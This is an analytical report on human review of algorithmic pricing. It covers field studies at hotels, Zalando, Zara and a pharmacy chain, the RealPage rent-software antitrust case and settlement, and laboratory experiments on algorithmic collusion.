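No hotel tried full delegation, so the comparison is a simulation of hotel profits, and it doesn't show what guests would have paid. Under the same model, keeping managers in charge is better where they have good information and enough time to use it. The researchers also picked hotels that were not next to another client of the same company, to reduce the risk of collusion in the data. The study is therefore informative about review within one firm but almost useless for judging whether review restrains prices across a market. Laboratory market experiments such as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*,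 where one group of participants could override the algorithm at any time, are better suited to that question.

### Consequences for approval thresholds

A firm that sends only large price changes to a person relies on that person to examine them. The hotel managers noticed large changes but copied nearly all of them.

This evidence is indirect because the hotels had no approval threshold and required a click for every change. A manager who received three requests a day instead of fifty might have time to examine each one, but that would need to be checked.

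A threshold also gives the vendor a different reason to distort its recommendations. Below the threshold, the vendor has no need to exaggerate, because an auto-accept setting applies the change anyway. Above it, a change may wait weeks for approval, so a vendor that wants prices to move would do better to split a large change into steps just small enough to avoid review. Garcia and colleagues did not study this case, but it follows from the incentive in their model. This risk is another reason to measure the threshold from the last price that a person approved.

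The hotel software also made accepting the recommended price much easier than entering a different one. A firm that wants independent judgment could put a box for a different price next to the accept button, so that both options take about the same effort.

A firm can measure d, the chance that a reviewer catches a mistake, by adding deliberate errors to the list of recommendations. Suppose it raises 20 recommended prices by 15% for no reason and blocks those prices from reaching customers. If the reviewers approve 17 of them, they have caught three, so d is about 15%, whatever the usual acceptance rate is.

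### Zalando: which overrides help the seller

At the hotels, recommended prices took effect only when a manager acted. Zalando's software applies its discounts automatically, but managers can override them. Three Zalando employees and an academic economist tested the value of those overrides by blocking some of them at random (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*).

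Category managers propose the overrides, and each is responsible for one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They know about fashion trends that the software can't detect, and they choose products where they think they can improve on its price. They can only lower the price, and they must apply the same discount in every country, while the software sets a separate one for each. Overrides made up about 7% of daily prices, but the products affected brought in about 15% of revenue.

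A pricing manager in each country then accepts or rejects the overrides in whole batches, which can contain thousands of products. The pricing manager considers only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business targets. A category manager needs this approval to charge less than the software recommends, whereas the software's higher price takes effect by default.

The smaller of the two experiments lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit its risk, Zalando included only overrides that it expected to do badly. It predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and kept the bottom half. It then grouped similar products and blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen half of the groups. Grouping made shoppers who switched from one shirt to another less likely to distort the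 comparison. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adapt to it.

The larger experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of the predicted quality of the overrides. The table shows how blocking overrides affected the products for which managers had proposed them.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
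|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment, expected to do badly | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (uncertain) |
| Larger experiment, lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (uncertain) |
| Larger experiment, higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

"Uncertain" means the result could easily be due to chance. The 237% looks large partly because the starting figure was small. With overrides in place, one half of those products made a profit and the other half a loss, which partly cancelled out. The direction is clear, but the percentage is a poor guide to how much money was at stake.

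Blocking every override had no clear effect on revenue or profit across Zalando's whole range, including products with no overrides. This average combines good and bad decisions by managers. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides reduced profit on those products by about a third, so in those cases the managers had improved on the software's recommendations.

The discounts were the same size in both halves, where blocking overrides raised prices by 14%, but shoppers responded to them differently. Suppose an item costs Zalando €40, the software prices it at €60, and an override lowers the price to €52. The profit on each sale falls from €20 to €12. If the shop would have sold 100 items at €60, it earns €2,000 without the override. If shoppers respond to the override as they did in the higher-ranked half, sales roughly double to 200 and profit rises to €2,400. If they respond as they did in the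 lower-ranked half, sales rise to only 137 and profit falls to €1,644.

Uniform discounts explain some of the weaker overrides. When Zalando blocked overrides, prices for the same product varied more between countries, as they should if demand differs. Managers also told the researchers that they sometimes distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it calculated prices.

Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides worked because they went beyond the software's own safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change. Reviewers at Zalando may therefore have improved the software's prices by breaking limits that were too tight for a particular product, whereas in the theory of Chen and colleagues people improve them by setting limits.

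Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking overrides that are forecast to do badly, since the forecast could distinguish better overrides from worse ones in advance. This uses the software to evaluate overrides of its own recommendations, but they ranked the overrides before the experiment, and the ranking held up against actual sales in both experiments. The short duration is a more serious problem, because managers often cut a price to clear stock that isn't selling, and a two-week experiment may end before the cost of leftover clothes appears.

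The results look quite different for customers. Suppose a product costs €50 with an override and €57 without it, a difference of 14%. For every 100 items that customers buy at €50, they would buy 61 at €57. They pay €7 more for each of those 61 items, or €427 in total. They lose another €137 on the 39 purchases they no longer make, if they valued those items at about €53.50 on average. Blocking the override therefore costs customers about €560, less whatever they save by finding a good alternative.

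This holds for overrides in both halves of the ranking. A filter that blocks the lower-ranked half would take discounts away from customers, and the larger experiment found no clear gain in profit from blocking them. The experiments also don't show how well a manager would catch an excessive price increase, except where the manager responded with a discount.

### Zara: selling out instead of earning more

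Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced software that recommended price cuts for its clearance sales. A trial in two countries in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and the company expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven sales campaigns between 2010 and 2013 to find out why many managers did not follow them.

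In the winter 2010 campaign, managers of countries where Zara owned the shops followed the software in 61.0% of decisions, set a lower price than it recommended in 22.6% and set a higher one in 16.4%. Managers of franchise countries, where another firm ran the shops, followed it in only 46.4% of decisions, went lower in 38.5% and higher in 15.1%. These rates are not comparable with the 84% at the hotels, which covers only price changes, because Zara's include decisions to leave a price unchanged when the software recommended no change.

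Managers often cut prices when the software recommended waiting. The median recommendation was no further cut that week, while the median decision was a cut of 19.9%. Zara's rules did not allow prices to rise during a clearance sale, so managers could not reverse a cut made too early.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the disagreement to an old habit. Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices when they had more weeks of stock than weeks left in the sale. Selling everything can earn less than selling most of it at a higher price, but unsold clothes are easier to see than lost revenue. With the software in place, each extra week the stock was expected to last still made managers about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. Bad incentives don't explain the disagreement, because managers' bonuses depended on revenue, which the software was also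 meant to increase.

More work did not always lead to more copying. Managers set one price for each category, a set of products that moved together. In countries with Zara's own shops, each additional category in a product group made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the software. They tended to fall back on another old habit, merging categories so that they had fewer prices to set. In franchise countries, each additional category made managers 1.5 percentage points less likely to depart from the software. The managers for Zara's own shops worked together at headquarters, and the paper suggests that they may have wanted to prove themselves in front of colleagues. That explanation is a guess, but the difference is a reason not to assume that all overloaded reviewers behave alike.

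Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a measure of the revenue earned so far, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the same manager's figure from the previous year for comparison. The rate at which franchise managers followed the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers for Zara's own shops. Among the franchise managers who had followed it least, the rise was about 15 points. Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. The comparison group, the managers for Zara's own shops, had also helped to design the screen.

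Seeing one reference number thus changed how often managers accepted recommendations, by helping them see that Zara's goal was revenue. Customers may have been worse off as a result, because managers who overrode the software had more often set prices below its recommendation than above it.

### Pharmacies: discretion that raised prices

Managers who are free to set prices do not always lower them. Liang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, studied a pharmacy chain that let store managers set prices as an experiment. *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (Gies College of Business, 2024) describes it as a large Chinese chain. The hope was that managers would use what they knew about local customers and competitors.

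The managers did not change prices for the first two months. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, and sales and revenue fell sharply. Losses were greatest at stores whose managers had little experience and at stores with little competition. Customers of the stores with little competition would also have had the fewest alternatives.

In the laboratory experiments in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, participants also tended to raise prices. They raised them further when they had to click to see how demand would respond than when the screen showed it directly, which suggests that a firm could reduce this bias by changing the display. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback also appeared to reduce it.

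This test gave managers discretion rather than asking them to review a program's recommendations, but it still matters for review because an override is a use of discretion. At Zalando, where managers could only lower prices, a poor override lost the company money but gave customers a lower price. A pharmacy manager who could raise prices harmed both company and customers. A firm that wants review to protect customers could let reviewers reduce or reject an increase but not enlarge it.

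### How overrides change what the software learns

An override affects later recommendations as well as today's price, because the software learns from sales at the prices customers saw. If a manager never approves a price above €120 for a room, the software collects no evidence about demand at €140.

Overrides can also make pricing software's recommendations worse, even when each override is right. Suppose a hotel sells 40 rooms at €100 on an ordinary night and would sell 30 at €120. On conference nights it sells 50 at €120. The manager knows the conference calendar and raises the price to €120 only on those nights. Software without the calendar has records of 40 rooms sold at €100 and 50 at €120, so it infers that a higher price doesn't reduce sales. It then recommends €120 for an ordinary night, when guests would pay more and revenue would fall from €4,000 to €3,600. Recording "conference"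 as the reason for each override would let the software separate the effect of the event from the effect of the price.

CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical study by the consultancy's Maxime Cohen and three co-authors. They find that people and software together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgment differs enough from the software's to provide new information and is not so biased that it spoils the data. A manager who copies every recommendation adds nothing, while one who always prefers high prices produces data mostly about high prices.

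According to CRA, early overrides are useful because they improve what the software learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. This suggests that a firm should not judge a new system's reviewers only by the profit on the prices they change, because an override that loses a little money in the first month may supply information that improves thousands of later prices. Once the software has learned, an override needs a more specific justification, such as an event missing from the data.

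In *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, Miroshnichenko (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that human approval makes old data safe to reuse. The paper considers a self-learning pricing algorithm for holiday lets, which get so few bookings that learning from scratch could take years. It argues that if the same person approved prices before and after the software was introduced, the prices guests saw would follow the same pattern in both periods. The software could then learn from the old records as if it had set those prices itself, and would need about 30 booked nights to become useful instead of about 150.

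The argument fails when the old and new systems recommend different prices. Suppose a manager accepts half of all recommendations and otherwise charges €100. If the old system always recommended €90 and the new one always recommends €120, guests used to see a mixture of €90 and €100 and now see €100 and €120. According to the paper's appendix, the two patterns match only if the recommendations do. The paper's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.000, which indicates that the two sets of prices differ, although Miroshnichenko reads it as a strong match.

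The evidence for faster learning is also weak. It comes from one property with two rooms, and the test bookings were simulated with a model fitted to the same past data that the software learned from. Old records may still be a useful starting point, but human approval does not remove the need to correct for how the old prices were set.

The paper's method of recording prices is more useful than its theorem. It stores the recommended price and the final price separately, so that a booking the manager's price brought in isn't credited to the software's recommendation. A firm that keeps only the final price can't make this distinction, or work out how often its reviewers disagreed with the software and whether they were right.

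## Rental software that made rejecting a recommendation difficult

RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, measured for years how often landlords followed its recommendations, and a lawsuit has made some of the figures public. The landlords had a person look at the recommended rents every morning, so each rent was nominally a human decision.

Most of what is known about that review comes from the Department of Justice, which sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the case in January 2025. The amended complaint quotes internal guidance, emails and testimony. These quotations are stronger evidence than the department's own description of events, but the department selected them. RealPage later settled without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has found that its software raised rents. The complaint's detailed account of the daily routine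 is therefore still an allegation.

### The morning review

RealPage's two main pricing products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, covered about 3 million flats. Every night they produced a new price recommendation for each floor plan, a group of similar flats in one building. Property managers had until 9:30 a.m. to review the recommendations. For each floor plan, a manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different rent.

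A RealPage pricing adviser then put the agreed prices into effect within an hour. If the manager disagreed with the direction of a change, for example by wanting a cut when the software recommended an increase, the adviser stopped the process and took the dispute to the manager's superior. Some landlords used their own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisers, but RealPage trained and examined those revenue managers first.

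A manager could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to decline them one by one and give a written business reason for each. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage told managers that preferring another price was not a sufficient reason. The reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as building work nearby. A manager who thought the rent was too high for the neighbourhood would have struggled to meet that test, because the model was already supposed to account for the local market.

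Suppose a manager has 12 floor plans and thinks that four of the recommended rents are too high. Accepting all 12 takes a minute, but if each written reason takes five minutes, declining those four takes 20, and the regional manager may then call. Keeping yesterday's rent counted as declining, so it also needed a reason. At the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, by contrast, the old price stayed in place when a manager did nothing.

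Asking managers for reasons can help improve the software. A landlord's head office may also have good reason to distrust local discretion, as the pharmacy chain did when its store managers raised prices and lost revenue. One RealPage client praised the escalation system because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. But RealPage asked for reasons only when managers declined a recommendation, and the reasons were judged by its advisers, whose job included increasing acceptance of recommendations. A landlord that wanted careful review would also ask for a reason when a manager accepted an unusually large increase.

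Clients of the advisory service also agreed to adjust leasing agents' commissions to favour revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy. A manager who wanted to cut the rent to fill empty flats was therefore arguing against the agreed measure of success.

The advisers also worked for competing landlords. In at least 683 zip codes, one adviser was responsible for properties run by different landlords, and the complaint says RealPage did nothing to avoid this. An adviser who questioned a manager's proposed rent cut might also have been advising the nearby building that the manager wanted to undercut.

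### Auto-accept with limits of 0%

RealPage wanted landlords to review fewer recommendations over time. In its guidance for new clients, it told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on. Its training material described building enough trust that clients would eventually let auto-accept run with limits so wide that it in effect accepted every recommendation.

RealPage trained its advisers to persuade landlords who did not want auto-accept to switch it on with limits of 0%. This had no immediate effect on rents or on the manager's workload. According to the complaint, the purpose was to settle whether to use auto-accept, so that later conversations would only be about how wide the limits should be. Even a small increase from 0% to 1% lets some rents change without anyone deciding on them.

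Competitors sometimes knew each other's settings. In January 2018 the head of revenue management at Willow Bridge, a large property manager, asked their counterpart at Greystar, a rival, how Greystar used auto-accept. Greystar's director replied with its standard daily and weekly limits and the days on which it used the feature. A landlord that knows this can estimate how quickly a rival will follow a rent increase, which makes raising rents first less risky.

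### What an override left unchanged

A manager who overrode a recommendation changed the rent for the floor plan. The software then used that figure to price each flat, adjusting for how long it had been empty, when the lease would end and features such as the view. The adjustment for the lease's end date could only raise the rent. If too many leases were due to expire in the same month, the software charged more for new leases ending then, so that fewer flats would become vacant together.

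Suppose the software recommends $2,000, the manager overrides it with $1,950, and the adjustment for a twelve-month lease adds $30, so the tenant's quote is $1,980. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment also depended on confidential data about when competitors' flats would become vacant, so even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would have charged rents that reflected that data.

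The software could also recommend higher rents when a building had too many empty flats. If it predicted that demand was too weak to reach the landlord's occupancy target, a feature called revenue protection lowered the target instead of the rent. For example, a building might earn $27,200 a month by letting 16 flats at $1,700, but $28,000 by letting 14 at $2,000. In June 2023 one landlord told RealPage that "something in your model is broken" because rents were not falling much despite the vacancies. Managers could override the recommended rent, but they could not turn the feature off.

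Managers checking a recommendation saw a chart of rents at similar properties chosen by RealPage's software. One client asked why its comparison group included buildings more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage answered that without the distant buildings, the client's property would have been at the top of its market, making it harder for the software to recommend increases. Clients could ask RealPage to add or remove properties, but a manager who trusted the chart would have been checking the recommendation against a comparison designed to support it.

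Some managers asked competitors directly about their prices. In September 2021, a property manager at Cortland, another landlord in the case, phoned two rivals for theirs before deciding how to act on YieldStar's recommendations. Looking up a rival's advertised price is a sensible way to check a recommendation, but asking the rival directly threatens competition because each side can learn what the other intends.

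### The disputed acceptance rate

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords nationwide accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The complaint also gives acceptance rates under two looser definitions.

| Final rent within | Range for a $2,000 recommendation | Share of final rents |
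|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

RealPage responded to the lawsuit by saying that its customers had full discretion over their rents. The first row appears to support this, since managers departed from the recommendation by more than 1% at least half the time. The last row appears to support the government, which argues that the 1% definition understates the software's influence. A RealPage employee had similarly said that the gap between the two prices was more useful than a count of acceptances.

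None of the three rows measures influence directly. If yesterday's rent was $1,990 and the software recommends $2,000, a manager who ignores the recommendation and keeps the rent at $1,990 still counts as having accepted it. A manager who knows the area well might also choose a rent within 5% of the software's figure without looking at it.

Acceptance rates can also understate the software's influence. If a manager always charges 4% less than the software recommends, an increase in the recommendation from $2,000 to $2,100 raises the rent from $1,920 to $2,016. By RealPage's definition, this manager never accepts a recommendation, yet the rent rises by the same percentage as the recommendation. To measure influence, a researcher would need to see how much the final rent changes when the recommendation changes, as Garcia and colleagues did for the hotels.

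The figures also don't show whether managers who overrode the software set rents above or below its recommendations. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, one participant said that the model was too slow to respond at about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were setting rents above its recommendations. Such overrides lower the acceptance rate and so count as evidence of independence, but they don't help tenants.

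Naked Capitalism's *MAGA Antitrust Is Officially Dead* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 80–90%, from the renters' complaint. It does not explain how close a rent had to be to the recommendation to count. The figure is close to the one in the table's 5% row, so the two sides may disagree more about the definition than about what landlords charged.

Even complete freedom to refuse a recommendation may not be a legal defence. In a March 2024 court brief quoted by Naked Capitalism, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission argued that competing landlords who jointly delegate key parts of their pricing to a common algorithm break the law even if they keep some authority to deviate from it. The RealPage settlement left the agencies' interpretation untested.

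### How much the software added to rents

Estimates of how much renters were overcharged vary widely. A plan for compensating renters in a separate private lawsuit uses overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. That is $40 to $260 a month on a $2,000 rent. But the plan is meant to divide a fixed sum among renters, so each renter's share would be the same even if every estimate were double the true figure. The estimates are therefore better evidence of which markets were worse affected than of how large the effect was.

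A White House report estimated that this kind of pricing cost American renters nearly $4 billion in 2023, and called the figure conservative, Common Dreams reported. RealPage said in 2023 that about 4.8 million flats used its revenue management products. Spread over those flats, the cost would be roughly $70 a month each, but this is only a guide to the scale because the White House figure may also cover other vendors' customers.

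Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), an unpublished manuscript, presents some evidence that the software makes pricing more efficient and some that it helps landlords coordinate. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, cites the manuscript's finding that where more landlords priced by algorithm, rents fell faster when predicted demand was low. This counts against the idea that the software only pushes rents up, but rents could still be higher on average, since they can fall quickly from a level that was too high. Landlords chose whether to adopt the software, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their rents.

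RealPage maintains that its use of confidential data lowered rents. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’* that the rents tenants pay are typically lower than advertised ones. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month and gives one month free on a twelve-month lease, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. Software that uses only advertised rents would treat $2,000 as the market rent.

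The argument is reasonable within limits, but RealPage also advised landlords to stop offering free months and similar discounts. A presentation it gave to a client in 2023 showed that the share of flats with such offers had fallen from about 30% in 2013 to under 15%. A strong rental market could explain part of that fall. If the advice contributed, RealPage was helping to remove the discounts that, according to Weissman, made its data good for tenants.

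The complaint cites one landlord that told RealPage it had raised its rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, and that competitors' rents had risen along with its own. Without a similar building that did not use the software, we can't tell how much rents would have risen anyway.

It would be most useful to compare neighbourhoods where one landlord uses the software with those where most do. If rents rose more where more competitors used it, that would be evidence of coordination rather than better forecasting. Margins at German petrol stations provided similar evidence.

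### What the settlement changed

In November 2025 RealPage and the government agreed on rules for the software, set out in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). Several of these rules concern the morning review.

RealPage may no longer prohibit, discourage or impede overrides. It may not offer landlords incentives to accept recommendations, or reward its own staff for getting them to do so. Its advisers can still discuss rents with individual landlords, as long as they rely on public data or that landlord's own data. Landlords may also record in the software why their managers overrode a recommendation. A landlord could therefore still require a written reason for every refusal and send disputes to the regional manager, as long as this was its own policy and not RealPage's.

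Auto-accept remains available, but each landlord has to choose its own limits instead of inheriting the vendor's defaults. The judgment sets no maximum for these limits, so a landlord can make them wide enough that the software again accepts almost every recommendation automatically.

Other rules remove features that favoured increases. Daily limits on how far a recommendation can move must be the same in both directions, and the landlord sets the percentage. If recommendations may go 5% above the top of the market range, they must also be able to go 5% below the bottom. With a range of $1,800 to $2,200, the software could recommend rents from $1,710 to $2,310. The software may no longer respond to weak demand by reducing the number of flats it aims to let. These changes make it neutral between increases and cuts, but a rule designed to protect tenants from mistakes would go further and make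 increases harder to approve.

The restrictions on data go further, because the software may no longer use confidential data from competing properties to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force, but the models can't identify effects in areas smaller than a state. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) bases these restrictions on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from their competitors' confidential data.

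A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The government can also inspect the software's code.

Greystar, the country's largest landlord, had agreed in August 2025 to its own terms, which govern what a customer may use. RealPage's terms govern what a vendor may sell.

| | RealPage | Greystar |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | May not impede them or reward acceptance | May not use software that requires or rewards acceptance |
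| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own limits | No separate rule |
| Limits on rent cuts | Must match the limits on increases | Greystar or the building's owner must choose them, without using rivals' confidential data |
| Rivals' confidential data in training | Allowed if old enough | Not allowed, with one exception |
| Monitor | Three years | Only if Greystar uses uncertified software or breaks the terms |
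| Length | Seven years | Five years |

Greystar's rule on training data has a large exception that lets the company use any product that complies with RealPage's judgment, including one trained on competitors' old data. So although Greystar's rule looks stricter, RealPage's weaker rule applies whenever Greystar uses RealPage's revised software.

### Could rents still rise together?

The American Antitrust Institute doubts that these terms will restore competition. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each landlord could safely raise its rents by 10%, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice.

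If rents in a city are initially $2,000 and the software recommends $2,400, every manager might override it and enter $2,200. Because $2,200 is more than 8% below the recommendation, the acceptance rate would be zero under all three definitions in the complaint. Rents would still have risen by 10%, even though nobody had impeded an override and the software had used no confidential data.

The example depends on landlords not undercutting one another. A landlord with empty flats could charge $2,050 and fill them first, so each landlord would need some reason to expect that its competitors would not do the same. The hotel study suggests another weakness, which is that managers who know a vendor exaggerates learn to discount its advice, so a recommendation of 20% might move rents no more than an honest one of 5%. But even if landlords did not believe the number, it would still matter if each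 knew that the others had seen something similar and were likely to raise their rents too.

There is no evidence that RealPage has done this, and the institute presents it as a possibility. The institute does identify a real gap in the settlement, which restricts the data behind a recommendation and the pressure to accept it but doesn't limit how high the recommendation can be. One clause partly addresses this by letting the government ask for further measures within five years if the judgment fails to remedy the harm the government alleged. The government could use that clause well only if someone tracked rents in the affected cities, as the institute recommends.

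The institute also objects that landlords can still enter confidential information about their competitors, which the software may then use to calculate rents. The wording of the judgment supports this objection, but the institute is wrong to claim that RealPage may also train its models on such information, because the judgment forbids that. Letting landlords enter the information is still a serious problem in a market where a few large landlords already phone one another. Exchanging the information may itself be illegal, but the government would have to discover the exchange.

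The government received eight public comments on the settlement, and the Department of Justice stood by the terms in its response, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Some lawyers for the industry expected little to change. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, advice to landlords from the law firm Taft, said they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

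### Where the cases stand

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The judgment lasts until 2033, but the government can end it after four years. RealPage paid no damages under it. The government has also reached proposed settlements with landlords in the case, including Cortland, LivCor and, in July 2026, Willow Bridge.

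The ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit were not part of the RealPage settlement. When the judge approved it, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing (*RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Greystar had already paid $7 million to settle with nine states.

The private lawsuit has produced far more money. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, all of whom deny wrongdoing. According to IBTimes UK, about $222 million is left for renters after legal fees and expenses, before administrative costs. The settlements total less than a tenth of what the White House estimated renters had lost in 2023 alone, though a settlement reflects each side's chances in court as well as the harm. Renters have until 29 January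 2027 to claim, and their case against RealPage continues.

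## Whether human control keeps prices competitive across a market

Like the managers of the two shoe shops in the earlier example, a reviewer who makes no mistake can still approve an increase that harms customers. The increase may earn the seller more, but only while rivals keep their prices high too.

### When keeping prices high pays

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, by Normann and three colleagues, uses a game simple enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. In each round, both choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is 4 or less. If the prices are equal, each seller gets 30 customers.

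When both sellers charge 4, each earns 120. If one cuts its price to 3, it gets all 60 customers and earns 180, while the other earns nothing. When both charge 2, each earns 60, and a seller that cuts its price to 1 still earns 60, so undercutting no longer raises earnings. Prices of 2 or less therefore count as competitive, and prices of 3 and 4 as supra-competitive.

Cutting from 4 to 3 gains a seller 60 today. Whether this is worth it depends on how the rival responds and on δ, the chance that the game continues for another round. Suppose the rival responds by charging 0 for ever, so that neither seller earns anything again. A seller that keeps charging 4 expects 120 + 120δ + 120δ² and so on, which adds up to 120/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 180 once. Collusion pays if

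120 / (1 − δ) ≥ 180, so δ ≥ 1/3

Charging 0 for ever is an extreme response, because the rival gives up its own profit too. A milder rival might charge 1 for a single round, in which both sellers earn 30, and then return to 4. Only the next round differs, so it is enough to compare two rounds:

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, so δ ≥ 2/3

A milder punishment works only if the sellers are more likely to meet again. In the experiment, δ was 0.95, well above both thresholds. Over two rounds, a seller could expect 234 from colluding but only 208.50 from undercutting.

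Suppose software recommends a price of 4 and a person reviews it. A reviewer who looks only at today's profit overrides the recommendation and charges 3. A more far-sighted reviewer expects the rival to retaliate against a price cut and approves 4. In this game, the second reviewer serves the firm better but is worse for customers, who then pay 240 a round in total, compared with at most 120 at a competitive price.

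Slow review can weaken collusion. If the rival's reviewer takes an extra round to approve a price cut, the undercutting seller earns 180 twice before the rival retaliates. Over three rounds it expects about 378, compared with 342 from colluding, so a one-round punishment no longer deters it. The permanent punishment would still deter it after a 20-round delay. But a firm that is slow to approve price cuts is also slow to compete, so customers may not gain from the delay.

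### People who overrode a collusive algorithm

Real reviewers may not reason as the game assumes, so the researchers had 300 people in Germany play it. The algorithm they offered the players had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in simulations. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. Two copies would therefore keep the price at 4 indefinitely.

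The 300 participants were in three groups of 100. The first group set their own prices. The second could ask an algorithm for price recommendations and override them in any round. The third could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. Everyone played five games of many rounds each, with opponents redrawn for each game. The second and third groups had practised against the algorithm and knew that it aimed to maximise their long-run profit.

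| Group | Used the algorithm (first game, last game) | Average price, first game | Average price, last game | Average price, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set their own prices | – | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.95 |
| Recommendations they could override | 86%, 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.40 |
| Full delegation | 70%, 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.79 |

The prices are averages of what customers paid, which was the lower of the two sellers' prices. Full delegation raised prices at first, but by the last game both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it. The difference is clear for the group that could override the algorithm but less certain for full delegation, because one statistical test found a significant difference in the last game and another did not.

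Under full delegation, prices fell because sellers rarely delegated at the same time. When both did, the price was always 4 and each earned 120 a round. After the first game, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. In about half of all pairs, only one seller delegated. That seller earned 57 a round on average, while its rival earned 95.

Many of those rivals beat the algorithm without earning more themselves. They undercut it at 3, charged 1 during its punishment round, waited for it to return to 4, and undercut it again. This earned them 180 and 30 alternately, an average of 105, compared with 120 from cooperating. The seller using the algorithm averaged only 15. Rivals used this tactic in 44 of the 127 classified mixed pairs. Because the participants had practised against the algorithm and knew it was not exploitable, the researchers think they cared more about beating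 their opponent than about their own profit. Sellers who had lost out this way had good reason not to delegate again.

Participants who could override the algorithm often rejected the high price. They followed a recommendation of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. This also kept prices low, because the algorithm waited until both sellers charged 1 in the same round before it recommended 4 again, so a seller who charged 2 or 3 prolonged the punishment. When the algorithm first recommended going back to 4, 63% of participants did not follow the recommendation.

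The overrides helped customers but hurt the sellers. When both sellers received recommendations, each earned about 69 a round, compared with the 120 they would have earned by following them. A firm would see such overrides as mistakes and try to reduce them through training or incentives, or by making recommendations hard to reject, as RealPage allegedly did. If it succeeded, customers might lose the protection they had in this experiment.

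Experience also made people without software collude more. Their average price rose from 2.52 in the first game to 3.12 in the last, above the level the game defines as competitive. Human control of prices therefore doesn't guarantee competition, even when no algorithm is involved.

### Two sellers, three sellers and petrol stations

Sellers in these games chose whether to use the algorithm. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner used almost the same game but assigned the algorithm to sellers and added markets with three sellers. The prices for markets without people come from simulations, and the other prices are averages over three games.

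| Market | No algorithm | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no clear difference to the price, but replacing both raised it almost to 4. So keeping one person was enough, at least on average, to prevent near-perfect collusion.

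That average combines very different markets, and whether a human seller protected customers depended on how that person set prices. Werner estimates that by the last game 61% of people facing the algorithm cooperated with it at a price of 4, while 29% undercut it every second round. Customers paid 4 in the first case, and the price they paid alternated between 3 and 1 in the second.

A third seller changes the incentives. If all three charge 4, each earns 80. Undercutting still earns 180, and a punishment round at 1 earns 20. For a one-round punishment to deter undercutting,

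80 + 80δ ≥ 180 + 20δ, so δ ≥ 5/3

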